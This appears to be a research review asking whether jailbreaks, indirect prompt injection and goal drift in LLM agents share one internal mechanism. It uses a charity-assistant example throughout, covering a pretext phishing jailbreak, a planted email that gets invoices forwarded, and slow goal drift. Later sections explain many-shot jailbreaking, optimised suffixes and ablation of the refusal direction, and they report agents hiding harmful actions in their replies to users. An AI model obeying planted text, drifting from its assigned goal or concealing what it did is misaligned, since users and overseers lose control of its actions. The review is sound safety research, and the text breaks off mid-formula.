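# Do Jailbreaks, Prompt Injection and Goal Drift in AI Agents Share One Mechanism?

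## The three failures and the tools used to study them

Large language models produce text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece based on all the text before it. Companies train them further to work as assistants, which follow instructions and refuse certain requests, and increasingly run them as agents, which carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or an email account. A jailbreak is input, usually from the user, that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. In prompt injection, a model follows instructions from a less trusted source as if they came from a more trusted one. In goal drift, an agent gradually departs from its assigned goal over many steps, with or without an attacker. In each case, something in the incoming text overrides a rule or goal that should have held. The shared-mechanism hypothesis is that one internal cause or component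 accounts for all three failures.

### One stream of text

A chat model receives the company's instructions, the user's questions, fetched web pages and its own earlier output as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Special markers called role tags show where each stretch of text begins and which source it came from. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) uses five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Each tag indicates how the model should treat the text inside it. User text comes from outside and may be hostile, but the model needs to answer it. Reasoning text is the model's own working, which it should trust and act on. The model should use tool text, such as a web page, as information and never follow instructions in it.

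For example, an assistant might read email and manage a small charity's budget. Its system message forbids payments to new suppliers without the director's approval and sets the goal of spending each quarter's budget with the lowest-emission suppliers. Staff type requests as users, and emails arrive as tool results.

When these sources disagree, the model should follow the one ranked higher in the instruction hierarchy. Wallace and colleagues proposed the idea in 2024, and *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a training project at OpenAI, gives the current order as system, developer, user, then tool. If the system message forbids the model to reveal a PIN and the user asks for it, the model should refuse. Guo and colleagues also write the rule as a procedure that starts with the set of all possible responses, B₀, and goes through the roles from the top. For each role i,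 Cᵢ is the set of responses that its instructions allow. If any responses left from the previous step are also in Cᵢ, the procedure keeps only those, so Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ. If none are, the set stays the same, Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, and the lower instruction is ignored. This second case applies when a staff member wants a new printing firm paid today, with or without approval. The system message has already removed every response that makes such a payment, so the assistant should write to the director instead.

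The formula covers only instructions that conflict. Suppose a user asks the assistant to summarise an inbox, and a stranger's email in it asks the assistant to forward last month's invoices. The system message doesn't forbid forwarding, and the assistant could do both tasks. Read literally, the formula would therefore allow the assistant to follow the stranger's instruction. Ye and colleagues give a stricter reading of the tool tag that would prevent this, because under it an email has no authority to instruct anyone, whether or not it conflicts with another instruction.

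Developers train the model to follow the hierarchy because the tags alone do not enforce it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many security weaknesses in language-model applications to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel. Its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning compares this flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

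The sequence grows as an agent works. NIST describes an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, acts on the output (for instance, by running a function the model selected), and puts the result into the next prompt. On Monday morning, the charity's assistant has a system message and a request to deal with the post. The model writes some reasoning and a command to open the inbox. The software runs the command and appends the emails under a tool tag. The model then processes the whole sequence and writes its next command. After some weeks, the system message can be a short passage at the start of a very long record, most of which outsiders or the model wrote. In a survey of jailbreaks against agents, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that every component and hand-over can become a target because outputs and stored state pass from stage to stage.

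### How the assistant fails

| Failure | Who supplies the pressure | What gives way | Usual span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Usually the user | A limit that developers trained into the model | One message or one conversation |
| Prompt injection (indirect) | An outsider whose text the model processes | The ranking of sources | One document, sometimes several |
| Goal drift | Anyone, or nobody in particular | The assigned goal | Many steps |

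In the jailbreak example, a staff member asks the assistant to write an email that poses as a supplier's bank and asks for login details. The assistant refuses, but writes the email when the staff member makes the same request under a pretext. NIST divides hand-made jailbreak methods into those that set the model's readiness to follow instructions against its safety goals and those that put the request in a form the model can handle but its safety training did not cover. Jailbreaks can also be gradual. NIST's taxonomy includes Crescendo, an attack that starts with harmless-looking messages and works up to the forbidden request over several turns.

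In the prompt injection, the director asks the assistant only for a summary of the inbox. A supplier's email contains a line asking the assistant to send the quarter's invoices to an outside address, and the assistant sends them. This is indirect injection, because the instruction arrived in material the assistant was processing. NIST gives nearly the same example, along with a more harmful one in which the planted message makes the assistant send similar messages to everyone in the contact list. The user is often the victim of an indirect injection, whereas in a jailbreak the user is usually the attacker. The act can also be an ordinary part of the assistant's job, as sending invoices is when the director asks for it, so a model that is very good at recognising harmful requests might find no reason to refuse.

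An agent can drift from its goal without a forbidden request or a planted command. Over several months, staff write to complain that the low-emission courier is slow, and a trustee forwards an article about a rival charity that cut its costs. The assistant gives a few orders to cheaper firms, then most of them. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) built a similar test. They define goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. They put agents in charge of a simulated investment portfolio with a goal such as keeping its emissions low. The agents then received news articles and stakeholder emails that favored profit but never directly instructed them to change their goal. In another version, the agent was first instructed to pursue a temporary goal and then had to return to the original one. Failing to sell the holdings from the temporary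 phase also counted as drift, so an agent can drift through inaction. Arike and colleagues use "drift" to describe a pattern of behavior. They make no claims about the agents' internal states, and several different internal causes could produce the same pattern.

The three failures overlap. A jailbreak that builds up over a long conversation looks much like drift, and NIST notes that an indirect injection can contain a jailbreak. In the portfolio test, the emails reached the agent in user messages, which rank below the system prompt that set the goal. An agent that gave in to the emails therefore let a lower-ranked source outweigh a higher one, even though nobody had given it an order.

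### What to call them

People who work on these attacks disagree about whether jailbreaking is a kind of prompt injection. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, has treated the two as parts of one problem. Its early list for language-model applications, OWASP (2023), described direct prompt injection as "jailbreaking" the system prompt. SC Media, a security news outlet, later summarised OWASP's 2025 position as treating jailbreaking as essentially a subset of prompt injection that gets a model to ignore its safety protocols altogether. That position comes from an older edition of the list. OWASP (2026) released a new one on August 3, 2026, with updated rankings and wider coverage of threats.

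Simon Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", complained in a March 2024 post that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking. In his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, jailbreaking attacks the safety filters inside the model, while prompt injection attacks an application built on the model by exploiting the way it combines a developer's trusted prompt with someone else's untrusted text. Without that combination, Willison says, there is no prompt injection. Sander Schulhoff had thought one was a subset of the other until an exchange on X that included Willison, and he explained his change of mind in Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*.

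NIST uses yet another classification, with a broad class called the "direct prompting attack", in which the attacker is the system's main user. A jailbreak is one kind of direct prompting attack, meant to get round restrictions on the model's output. Direct prompt injection is another kind, in which the user's instructions are added to higher-trust ones, such as a system prompt. Indirect prompt injection is a separate class, in which a third party attacks by controlling something the model will process. However, the document's pages on defences use "direct prompt injection" loosely for all direct prompting attacks.

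Mia and colleagues record an attack's point of entry separately from its aim, which is probably the most useful approach. The instruction can enter through a user's message, a web page, stored memory or another agent, and the aim can be to break a safety policy, steal data or redirect a task. They count an injection as a jailbreak only if it gets past an explicit safety policy. Ye and colleagues instead count a chat jailbreak as prompt injection only when it impersonates a more privileged role.

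These choices affect how the same model behaviour is classified. Suppose a staff member persuades the charity's assistant to pay a new supplier without approval. This looks like prompt injection by Willison's test, since untrusted text has overridden the developer's trusted prompt, and it also fits NIST's definition of direct prompt injection. Under Mia and colleagues' scheme, it could be a jailbreak if the payment rule counts as a safety policy.

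The way a taxonomy groups problems doesn't show whether they share a mechanism. Burns and frostbite are both skin injuries but have opposite causes, while scarlet fever and impetigo have separate names even though the same bacterium can cause both. So neither OWASP's grouping nor Willison's separation is evidence for or against the shared-mechanism hypothesis. The security taxonomies also cover only attacks, so even if they agreed, they could not settle how goal drift without an attacker relates to the other two failures.

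### Measuring behaviour and looking inside

A model's behaviour is often consistent with several causes. Ye and colleagues note that when a model gives the same output whichever role an instruction sits in, it may have misidentified the instruction's source, or it may have identified it correctly but not followed the ranking of roles. Guo and colleagues add that the model may simply be bad at the task in the test. Researchers therefore combine behavioural measures with tools that examine or alter a model's internal states.

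Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves their aim. If an assistant forwards invoices in response to 30 of 100 planted emails, the rate is 30%. The rate depends heavily on which of the agent's steps are checked. Mia and colleagues found that a defence can suppress an unsafe final answer while the agent's planning, memory or tool use remains unsafe, so a low rate may reflect only the final answer.

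The residual stream is a vector of numbers, kept for each token, that every layer of the model reads and adds to. When the assistant processes the word "invoice" in an email, the vector for that word might at first encode little more than which word it is. Later layers can add information from the surrounding text, such as that the word is part of a request.

A direction is a line in the space of these vectors along which some property varies. A common way to find one is to average the internal states over each of two sets of texts and subtract one average from the other. For polite and rude emails, d = (average on polite) − (average on rude) is a candidate politeness direction. A new email's position along d is its score. The same subtraction with harmful and harmless requests gives the refusal direction.

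A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's internal states. The usual kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the state by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability, such as the probability that an email concerns money. Ye and colleagues built a probe to study role confusion, a model's internal treatment of text as coming from the role it sounds like. In ordinary conversations, user text both carries a user tag and sounds like a user, so a probe trained on them could succeed by picking up style alone. To prevent this, they wrapped identical passages of web text in each of the five tags, so that the tag was the only difference to learn.

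AUROC measures how well a score separates two classes. For a detector of poisoned emails, it is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned email scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector with a high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. In a mailbox of 10,000 clean emails and ten poisoned ones, a threshold that flags 1% of the clean emails produces 100 false alarms and at most ten correct ones.

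Activation patching replaces an internal state in one run with the corresponding state from another run to test whether behaviour changes. Researchers could run the assistant on an email with a planted instruction and on the same email with a harmless sentence in its place. They would then copy the state at one layer and one token from the harmless run into the run with the planted instruction. If the assistant stops forwarding invoices, something in that state mattered to the decision.

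Steering means adding, removing or limiting a direction while the model runs. Adding a multiple of the politeness direction to each state should make the assistant's replies more polite, if the direction does control politeness. Removing the direction means subtracting the part of each state that lies along it.

Reading a model's internal state and editing it support different claims about mechanism. A probe might detect planted instructions almost perfectly from an assistant's internal states while the assistant goes on obeying them. The states then contain the information, but the computation that selects the next action may not use it, or something else may outweigh it, and the probe's accuracy cannot distinguish between these explanations. Patching and steering can test whether the state affects the action, because they change the state and leave the input alone. However, a large enough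 edit can disrupt almost anything a model does, so researchers need to compare it with an edit of the same size in a random direction and check that the model can still do ordinary work. If an edited assistant stops forwarding invoices because it can no longer write a valid command, the result is not evidence about prompt injection.

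## What a shared mechanism would mean and what it would predict

### Three strengths of the hypothesis

The claim that jailbreaks, prompt injection and goal drift share a mechanism could mean that they share a precondition, a cause or a component. These three claims differ greatly in strength, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

A common precondition means only that all three failures depend on the model having learned its boundaries in training, with nothing to enforce them. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes this for prompt injection, where the model settles conflicts between instructions with learned heuristics instead of hard constraints. Safety limits have the same weakness. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) note that training typically sets the boundary of the objectives an agent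 may pursue. An assigned goal is also just text that the model has learned to give weight to. So the precondition almost certainly holds. But it holds for everything a chat model does, including replying in the user's language, and it gives no reason to expect that fixing one failure would help with another.

A common cause means one kind of error starts all three failures. Suppose the charity's assistant gives too much authority to any text written in a confident managerial tone. A staff member's pretext, a supplier's planted line and a trustee's article could then all work for the same reason, even if the error happened in a different part of the model each time.

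A common component means that one internal state mediates all three failures. For example, a single direction in the residual stream might determine whether the assistant goes along with whatever the text encourages, and quite different errors could change the value along that direction. The failures could therefore share a component without sharing a cause, or the reverse. Three lamps can go out because their bulbs came from one bad batch (a common cause) or because they share a fuse, which any of several faults can blow (a common component). The shared-mechanism hypothesis requires a common cause or a common component, and the precondition alone is not enough.

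Siu and colleagues' formal definitions help show what an account of either kind has to explain. In a jailbreak, an authenticated user asks for an objective outside O, the set of permitted objectives. In an indirect injection, an unauthenticated source supplies the instruction and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. Both conditions must hold, so an assistant that takes an oven temperature from a recipe website has not fallen for an injection. In task drift, the agent's run of actions stops serving the task although no outside source commanded the change. In their example, a cooking assistant meant only to order ingredients puts a frying pan in the basket because the recipe recommends one. Sorting failures by the rule they break does not settle their mechanism, but harmful requests from a clear source and drift that nobody asked for are both hard to explain with a single cause.

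### Five candidate mechanisms

Ye and colleagues start from role confusion, in which a model misjudges where a passage came from and gives it the authority of the role it sounds like. The supplier's line about invoices is then treated like a request from the director. Role confusion explains injection most naturally, and Ye and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when their probe showed more of it. It also covers jailbreaks that imitate a system message or the model's own reasoning. It explains little when a staff member, correctly tagged and represented as a user, asks for a phishing email and gives a plausible excuse. Drift without an attacker is also hard to explain this way, because most of the text in the agent's record is correctly tagged. The account could be stretched to cover drift by supposing that the agent treats an old news article as an instruction. Researchers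 could test this with a probe, which should show the article moving towards the user or system role.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) instead explains jailbreaks by how chat models are trained. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and stay safe, and these objectives can compete. In one family of jailbreaks, the attacker asks the model to begin its answer agreeably. This instruction looks harmless, and training penalises refusals of harmless instructions, so the model complies. A refusal after such an opening would be very unlikely in ordinary text, so the model goes on to give the forbidden answer. When Wei and colleagues replaced the agreeable opening with a neutral greeting, GPT-4 stopped producing the harmful content.

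Competition between helpfulness and restraint could also explain drift, if an agent's tendency to help the people who write in outweighs its assigned goal. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) suggests something similar for agents that follow a user's goal over the one in the system prompt. Injection fits less well, because a planted request for ordinary work may not trigger any restraint for helpfulness to overcome, and the frying pan is even harder to explain this way because nobody wanted it.

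Wei and colleagues also needed a second cause to explain jailbreaks alone. They call it mismatched generalisation, meaning that safety training covers far fewer kinds of text than pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers still use both categories. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026), for example, tests mismatched generalisation by combining attack techniques that a model can resist one at a time. If jailbreaks alone have two causes, it seems unlikely that jailbreaks, injection and drift all have the same single cause. They could still share a component, because both causes of jailbreaks might lead to the same failure to refuse.

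A third account begins with in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input. Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, filled prompts with invented dialogues in which an assistant answered harmful requests, and then added a new request. Claude 2.0 resisted after five examples and gave way consistently after 256. On every task they measured, the effect followed a power law:

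−E[log P] = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples and P is the probability of the harmful response, so a smaller value on the left means the attack is more likely to succeed. C sets the starting point, α sets how quickly further examples help, and K is a floor. Harmless tasks followed the same kind of law, and Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a plain-language version of the work, says the attack can be seen as a special case of in-context learning. Standard safety training made a harmful answer less likely at the start but did not reduce α. For example, if α is 0.5 and K is zero, training that doubles C only means that the attacker needs four times as many examples for the same chance of success.

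An agent's record of its own earlier steps is also a long list of examples. After a few orders to cheaper couriers, another one continues the pattern. Arike and colleagues took their pattern-matching hypothesis for goal drift from the research on many examples, and found that agents drifted more as the researchers replaced more of the earlier steps with random strings. The hypothesis explains well how drift grows, but less well how the first such order came about. It explains almost nothing about a single planted sentence in an email, or a jailbreak that works in one short message.

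Many-shot jailbreaking could also count as source misjudgement, because the invented dialogues imitate the assistant's own past turns. Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes shifted the starting point but not the speed of learning, and if anything made the attack more effective, which would be surprising if success depended on correct assistant labels. But the model's internal representations of the odd labels came to resemble those of the real ones as the examples accumulated, so source misjudgement may develop gradually. Competition and continuation can also combine. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) looks for a contest between them in attention heads, the parts of a model that move information from one token to another.

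The fourth account concerns the persona, the character a model is acting as. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction linked to the default assistant character, along which a model can move through deliberate prompting or natural conversation. As the model moves away from that character, its habits of refusing harmful requests and keeping to its job would weaken. This fits role-play jailbreaks and slow changes over a long conversation. It does not fit injection well, because an assistant that sends invoices to whoever asks is still behaving like an assistant, though a gullible one. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports an injection contest in which most scenarios required the agent to carry out a harmful action and conceal it in its reply to the user. Agents did this thousands of times. An ordinary-looking reply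 does not prove that the internal persona stayed the same, but applying the persona account to injection would require showing that it changed.

Finally, the failures might begin in different ways but all pass through the same late decision to comply. They would then share a component without needing a common cause. *Jailbreak Context Lingers* (2026) cites research in which detecting harm and producing a refusal occupied separable internal directions, so a model could detect that a request is harmful and still fail to refuse. Jailbreaks fit this account well. Injection is harder to fit because an assistant that resists a planted instruction in an email usually ignores it and summarises the email without refusing anything. Ignoring and refusing may or may not depend on the same internal state. Some drift involves no decision to comply, as when an agent in the portfolio test failed to sell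 old holdings. The account can also become trivial, since every output passes through the model's last layers. It is useful only if the proposed component matters for all three failures and matters much less for ordinary work.

### Four tests

If a component is common to all three failures, its state should predict all three. Researchers can fit a direction or a probe on jailbreaks and then, without refitting it, score runs with planted emails and long runs in which an agent may drift. They should compare successes and failures on similar text, because otherwise the probe may only be detecting an urgent tone that attack texts tend to share.

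A stricter test, because it goes beyond prediction, is whether an edit found on one failure works on the others.

Researchers can also compare many models to see whether those that resist one failure resist the others, or train one model against one failure and measure the other two before and after. If the three share a cause, training that corrects the underlying error should improve all of them. Training that only teaches the model to recognise familiar attacks could leave the other two failures unchanged even if a common cause exists. Training could also make the model more cautious in general, in which case all three would appear to improve while the model became less useful.

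The common precondition predicts none of these results. The five accounts also predict different partial patterns, which may be more useful than a yes-or-no answer. If source misjudgement explains only some of the failures, an edit that corrects the perceived source should reduce successful injections and impersonating jailbreaks but not affect how the model responds to a plain harmful request. If the persona account explains only some of them, holding the persona steady should reduce role-play jailbreaks and some drift but not affect most injections.

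### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose researchers find a component by studying injections, then clamp it so that its value can't rise above a chosen limit. They try to cause each failure 100 times before clamping and 100 times after. For drift, an attempt succeeds if the agent abandons its goal under pressure. All the figures below are invented.

| Measure | Before the clamp | Result A | Result B | Result C |
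|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that succeed | 80% | 20% | 79% | 20% |
| Injections that succeed | 80% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Runs that drift | 80% | 20% | 81% | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 95% | 93% | 94% | 40% |

Chance cannot explain changes as large as a fall of 60 percentage points. At a rate of 80% with 100 attempts, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points, so a move to 79% or 81% is noise.

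Result A would be strong evidence for a common component, provided that an edit of the same size in a random direction left the rates near 80%. Raising the component on clean inputs should also produce all three kinds of failure. A fifth of the attempts still succeed in result A, so some attacks would work another way. Result A also wouldn't show which account is correct, because the component could represent either a misjudgment about the source of the text or a final decision to comply. Timing would help to distinguish the two, because a misjudged source should show up while the model is still processing the email, and a decision to comply should show up closer to when the model acts.

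In result B, the clamp works only on injections, so this component is not the shared one. Another component might be, or the failures could still have a common cause if the same kind of error occurs in several places. A fair search would find an edit for each failure and test it on the other two. That makes six transfer tests, and the results need not be symmetrical. For example, an edit found on jailbreaks might also stop injections at a later stage, even though clamping a component that only injections use would do nothing for jailbreaks.

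In result C, the three failure rates fall by the same amounts as in result A, but the assistant now completes fewer than half its ordinary tasks. Anyone who reported only the failure rates would mistake this damage for evidence of a shared mechanism.

### Why similar robustness across models proves little

Comparing models is the cheapest of the four tests, because it needs only attack success rates and no access to internal states. It is also the easiest to misread. Suppose that a model's resistance to jailbreaks is its general capability plus an unrelated quantity, and its resistance to injection is its capability plus a different unrelated quantity. If capability has variance σc² and each of the other quantities has variance σe², the correlation between the two kinds of resistance is

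r = σc² / (σc² + σe²)

With equal variances this gives 0.5, although nothing specific to either failure is shared. The correlation would disappear among models of equal capability.

Measured correlations between capability and robustness are less consistent than this, and their sign varies. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) scored the capability of 26 chat models, using the single combination of twelve benchmarks along which the models varied most, and correlated this with their safety scores. For three sets of jailbreaks the correlations ran from −28% to −43%, so more capable models tended to be somewhat less robust. For older tests using misleading or altered text, they ran from 46% to 82%. In Dziemian and colleagues' injection contest, with 13 models, more capable models had slightly lower attack success rates (r = −0.31), but this was not statistically significant (p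 = 0.3). *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which describes an earlier contest, likewise found that greater capability did not necessarily bring greater robustness.

Capability may therefore be a weak confound across the whole field and a stronger one within a model family. Among the Claude 4.5 models in the contest, attack success rates fell from 1.3% for Haiku to 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus, the most capable. Across developers, Dziemian and colleagues judged that model family and training recipe mattered more than capability. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2, although the two had similar scores on a test of graduate-level science. Differences between developers are probably the more serious problem for the comparison, because a developer that works hard against jailbreaks is likely to work hard against injection too.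 Its models could then do well on both through two unrelated fixes.

Models with a common ancestor are not independent evidence either. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested 150 small models that had all gone through the same safety training. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, then safety-trained each one twice, separately, changing only the random seed between repeats. For every pair of models, they compared how often each of about 3,200 jailbreak prompts got past refusal. The correlation was 0.984 for models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 for separate runs on the same data, and 0.779 for separate runs on different data. Counting close relatives as separate models would therefore mean counting nearly the same weaknesses repeatedly and overstating the evidence. The 13 models in the injection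 contest came from only nine developers.

Those correlations concern which prompts work. A model's overall jailbreak rate matters more for comparing types of failure, and Chang and colleagues found that the data played a larger role in that rate. The choice of pretraining data accounted for about 49% of the variation between models, although the uncertainty interval is wide, from 12% to 70%. The safety training was the same throughout, so the choice of pretraining text can raise or lower a model's jailbreak rate even though it seems to have little to do with safety. It could plausibly affect rates of prompt injection and goal drift too.

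Models that resist one failure but not another give researchers better evidence. Menon and colleagues put one goal in the system prompt and a contradictory one in a user message, and separately measured how well the same agents resisted drift. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system goal in every run and were also among the most resistant to drift, which on its own would suggest a common source of robustness. But Qwen3-235B, the next best at following the system goal, drifted noticeably in several settings. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted drift better than Qwen in those settings but mostly followed the user's contradictory goal. Ranking sources correctly is evidently not enough to prevent drift, and some models keep their goal fairly well without doing so. However, the conflict in this experiment came openly from a user, so the results are weak evidence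 of how the same models would treat a command hidden in an email.

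## Experiments that edit refusal inside chat models

Researchers who edit the internal states of chat models have most often studied refusal. Their experiments concern only jailbreaks, but they can show whether different jailbreaks share a mechanism.

### One direction that controls refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, reported that one direction controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its residual stream at the template tokens that close the user's turn, just before the reply starts. Scaled to length 1, the difference between the two average states is the refusal direction r:

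d = (average on harmful) − (average on harmless)

r = d / |d|

Each layer and token gave a different candidate. Arditi and colleagues kept the one that worked best on a separate set of instructions, where removing it had to stop refusals, adding it had to cause them, and other behaviour had to change little. They removed the direction from a state h with this formula:

h' = h − (h·r)r

Here h·r is a single number, the extent of h along r.

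Real states contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the average state is (5, 6) on harmful instructions and (2, 2) on harmless ones. Then d = (3, 4), which has length 5, so r = (0.6, 0.8). A new harmful request puts the model in the state h = (4, 7). Its extent along r is 4 × 0.6 + 7 × 0.8 = 8, close to the harmful average of 7.8 and far from the harmless average of 2.8. Removing the direction gives h' = (4, 7) − 8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.8, 0.6), whose extent along r is zero. This removes one of two dimensions here, but in a real model it leaves thousands of others unchanged. To cause a refusal, the researchers added d itself, which here moves the harmless average (2, 2) to the harmful average (5, 6).

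The 13 models ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Before the edit, they refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the direction removed at every layer and token, they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding d at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. In the largest model of each family, removing the direction changed scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning by no more than 1.5 percentage points, so the removal had not simply broken the models.

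On a standard set of harmful requests, the edited Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers 79.9% of the time without a system prompt, but only 22.6% of the time with its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. The model could still refuse after the edit, an early sign that refusal did not depend on the direction alone.

Arditi and colleagues also examined a real jailbreak, an optimised suffix, which is a usually meaningless string that a search algorithm finds and the attacker adds to the end of a request. They compared it with random suffixes of the same length on 128 harmful requests. The model's activation along the refusal direction stayed high with random suffixes but fell to about the level of harmless requests with the optimised one. With the optimised suffix, the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction also shifted their attention from the harmful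 request to the suffix.

This suggested a simple account of jailbreaks, in which every successful attack lowers the same number. The evidence was thin, since the experiment used one suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B. Arditi and colleagues also warned that the direction might represent something like harm or danger instead of refusal. Researchers still use their formulas, as in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), but later experiments have complicated this simple account of jailbreaks.

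### Recognising harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, recorded internal states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes a few template tokens later. They focused on the model's mistakes, both harmful requests that it accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the instruction, the model's state for an accepted harmful request was close to its states for other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, it was close to the states for other accepted requests. So the first position seems to encode whether the request is harmful, and the second whether the model will refuse it.

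The difference between harmful and harmless requests at the first position gives a harmfulness direction. The cosine of two directions measures how closely they align, and is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone cannot distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a request about baking a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". Commenting on the LessWrong post *llms encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a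 reader objected that a model answering "No" has not declined to answer. The researchers replied that the name "refusal" mainly describes the direction's function, and that the direction may elicit words of refusal more than any decision to decline. If so, it is quite close to the model's output and does little to explain why the model refuses.

For jailbreak prompts, the refusal signal was generally low, but the harmfulness signal remained high for some kinds of attack. In those cases, the models represented the request as harmful but complied anyway. However, the harmfulness signal may be less reliable than this suggests. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) compared Zhao and colleagues' monitor with the model's own refusals at a matched false-alarm rate. When the monitor read the end of the instruction, it caught about 23% of cases, roughly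 ten percentage points fewer than the refusals did.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, edited recognition and refusal separately in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. To find a recognition direction, they disabled the attention heads most responsible for refusal, then compared harmful with harmless prompts. To find the refusal direction, they measured what those heads normally add on harmful prompts and subtracted what they add on harmless ones. The two directions were nearly opposite in early layers, with a cosine of about −0.9, but about as unrelated as random pairs in deep layers.

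Adding the refusal direction to 100 harmless instructions raised refusals from zero to 96% in Llama, but only to 42% in Mistral and 18% in Qwen. Subtracting it from harmful requests had a large effect in all three models. On one benchmark, the share they answered harmfully rose from 2% to 80% in Llama, from 44% to 82% in Mistral and from 18% to 76% in Qwen.

The recognition direction gave a more divided result. Wu and colleagues added it to harmless prompts with ambiguous wording. Llama interpreted 42% of them as harmful but refused fewer than a tenth of those, which fits the idea of recognition without refusal. Mistral and Qwen refused more than 93% of the prompts they interpreted as harmful, so in those models recognition still led to refusal. In another test, they strengthened the recognition direction up to twentyfold while the refusal heads were off, and the model never refused. They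 count this as evidence that recognition and refusal are separate, but it mostly confirms that the refusal heads are necessary, since those heads were already disabled.

Recognition and refusal are therefore separable. Recognition normally triggers refusal, and an attacker can get past the system by interfering with recognition, refusal or the link between them.

### Different jailbreaks leave different traces

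In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured whether jailbreaks interfere with a model's harm signal, its refusal signal, or both. They ran three kinds of successful jailbreak on Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the two signals in a late layer, first at the end of the prompt and then while the model wrote its answer.

| Kind of jailbreak | Harm signal before the answer | Refusal signal before the answer | Both signals during the answer |
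|---|---|---|---|
| The model receives a persona to play | High | Low | High |
| An automated process rewords the request | Low | High | High |
| The request is disguised as computer code | Low | Low | Moderate |

The persona attack fits Zhao and colleagues' finding, though this does not show whether a change in the model's own persona caused the low refusal signal. The rewording attack does not fit the original account, because the model complied even though the refusal signal was high. Chua and colleagues write in places as if every successful attack suppressed refusal, but their own measurements show this exception. The three-way pattern appears only deeper in the model, and the two directions nearly merge around layer 12.

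In the persona and rewording attacks, both signals recovered as the model wrote the harmful answer, but apparently too late to stop it. Chua and colleagues then trained models so that harmful content would raise both signals together, before and during the answer. Across four jailbreak attacks, this cut the average success rate in Llama 3.1 8B to about a fifth of its previous level. Evidently, one training method can help against attacks that begin in different ways. But the training also rewarded explicit refusals of harmful requests, so coupling the signals may not explain the whole reduction.

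The optimised suffix also looks different when researchers trace it back through the prompt. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used activation patching on 40 pairs of prompts that differed in one key word, such as "bomb" and "cake". They copied activations from the harmful prompt into the harmless one and checked whether the model began to refuse. Apart from those at the harmful word itself, the activations most effective at causing refusal were in the middle layers, at the tokens just after that word. The effect weakened at later tokens and only partly recovered at the last one.

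A suffix comes after all of these tokens, and in this kind of model later text cannot change the states of earlier tokens. The early refusal signal can therefore be intact even when the signal at the end of the prompt, where Arditi and colleagues measured it, has nearly vanished. Their suffix probably let the model form the signal but kept it from reaching the answer.

### More than one refusal direction

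A difference of averages finds one direction, whether or not others exist. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched in another way. They began with a random direction and adjusted it step by step until adding it caused refusals, removing it made the model answer harmful requests, and removing it left answers to harmless requests unchanged. They then looked for whole regions in which every direction had these properties. Such a region is a cone, made up of all the combinations

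r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero

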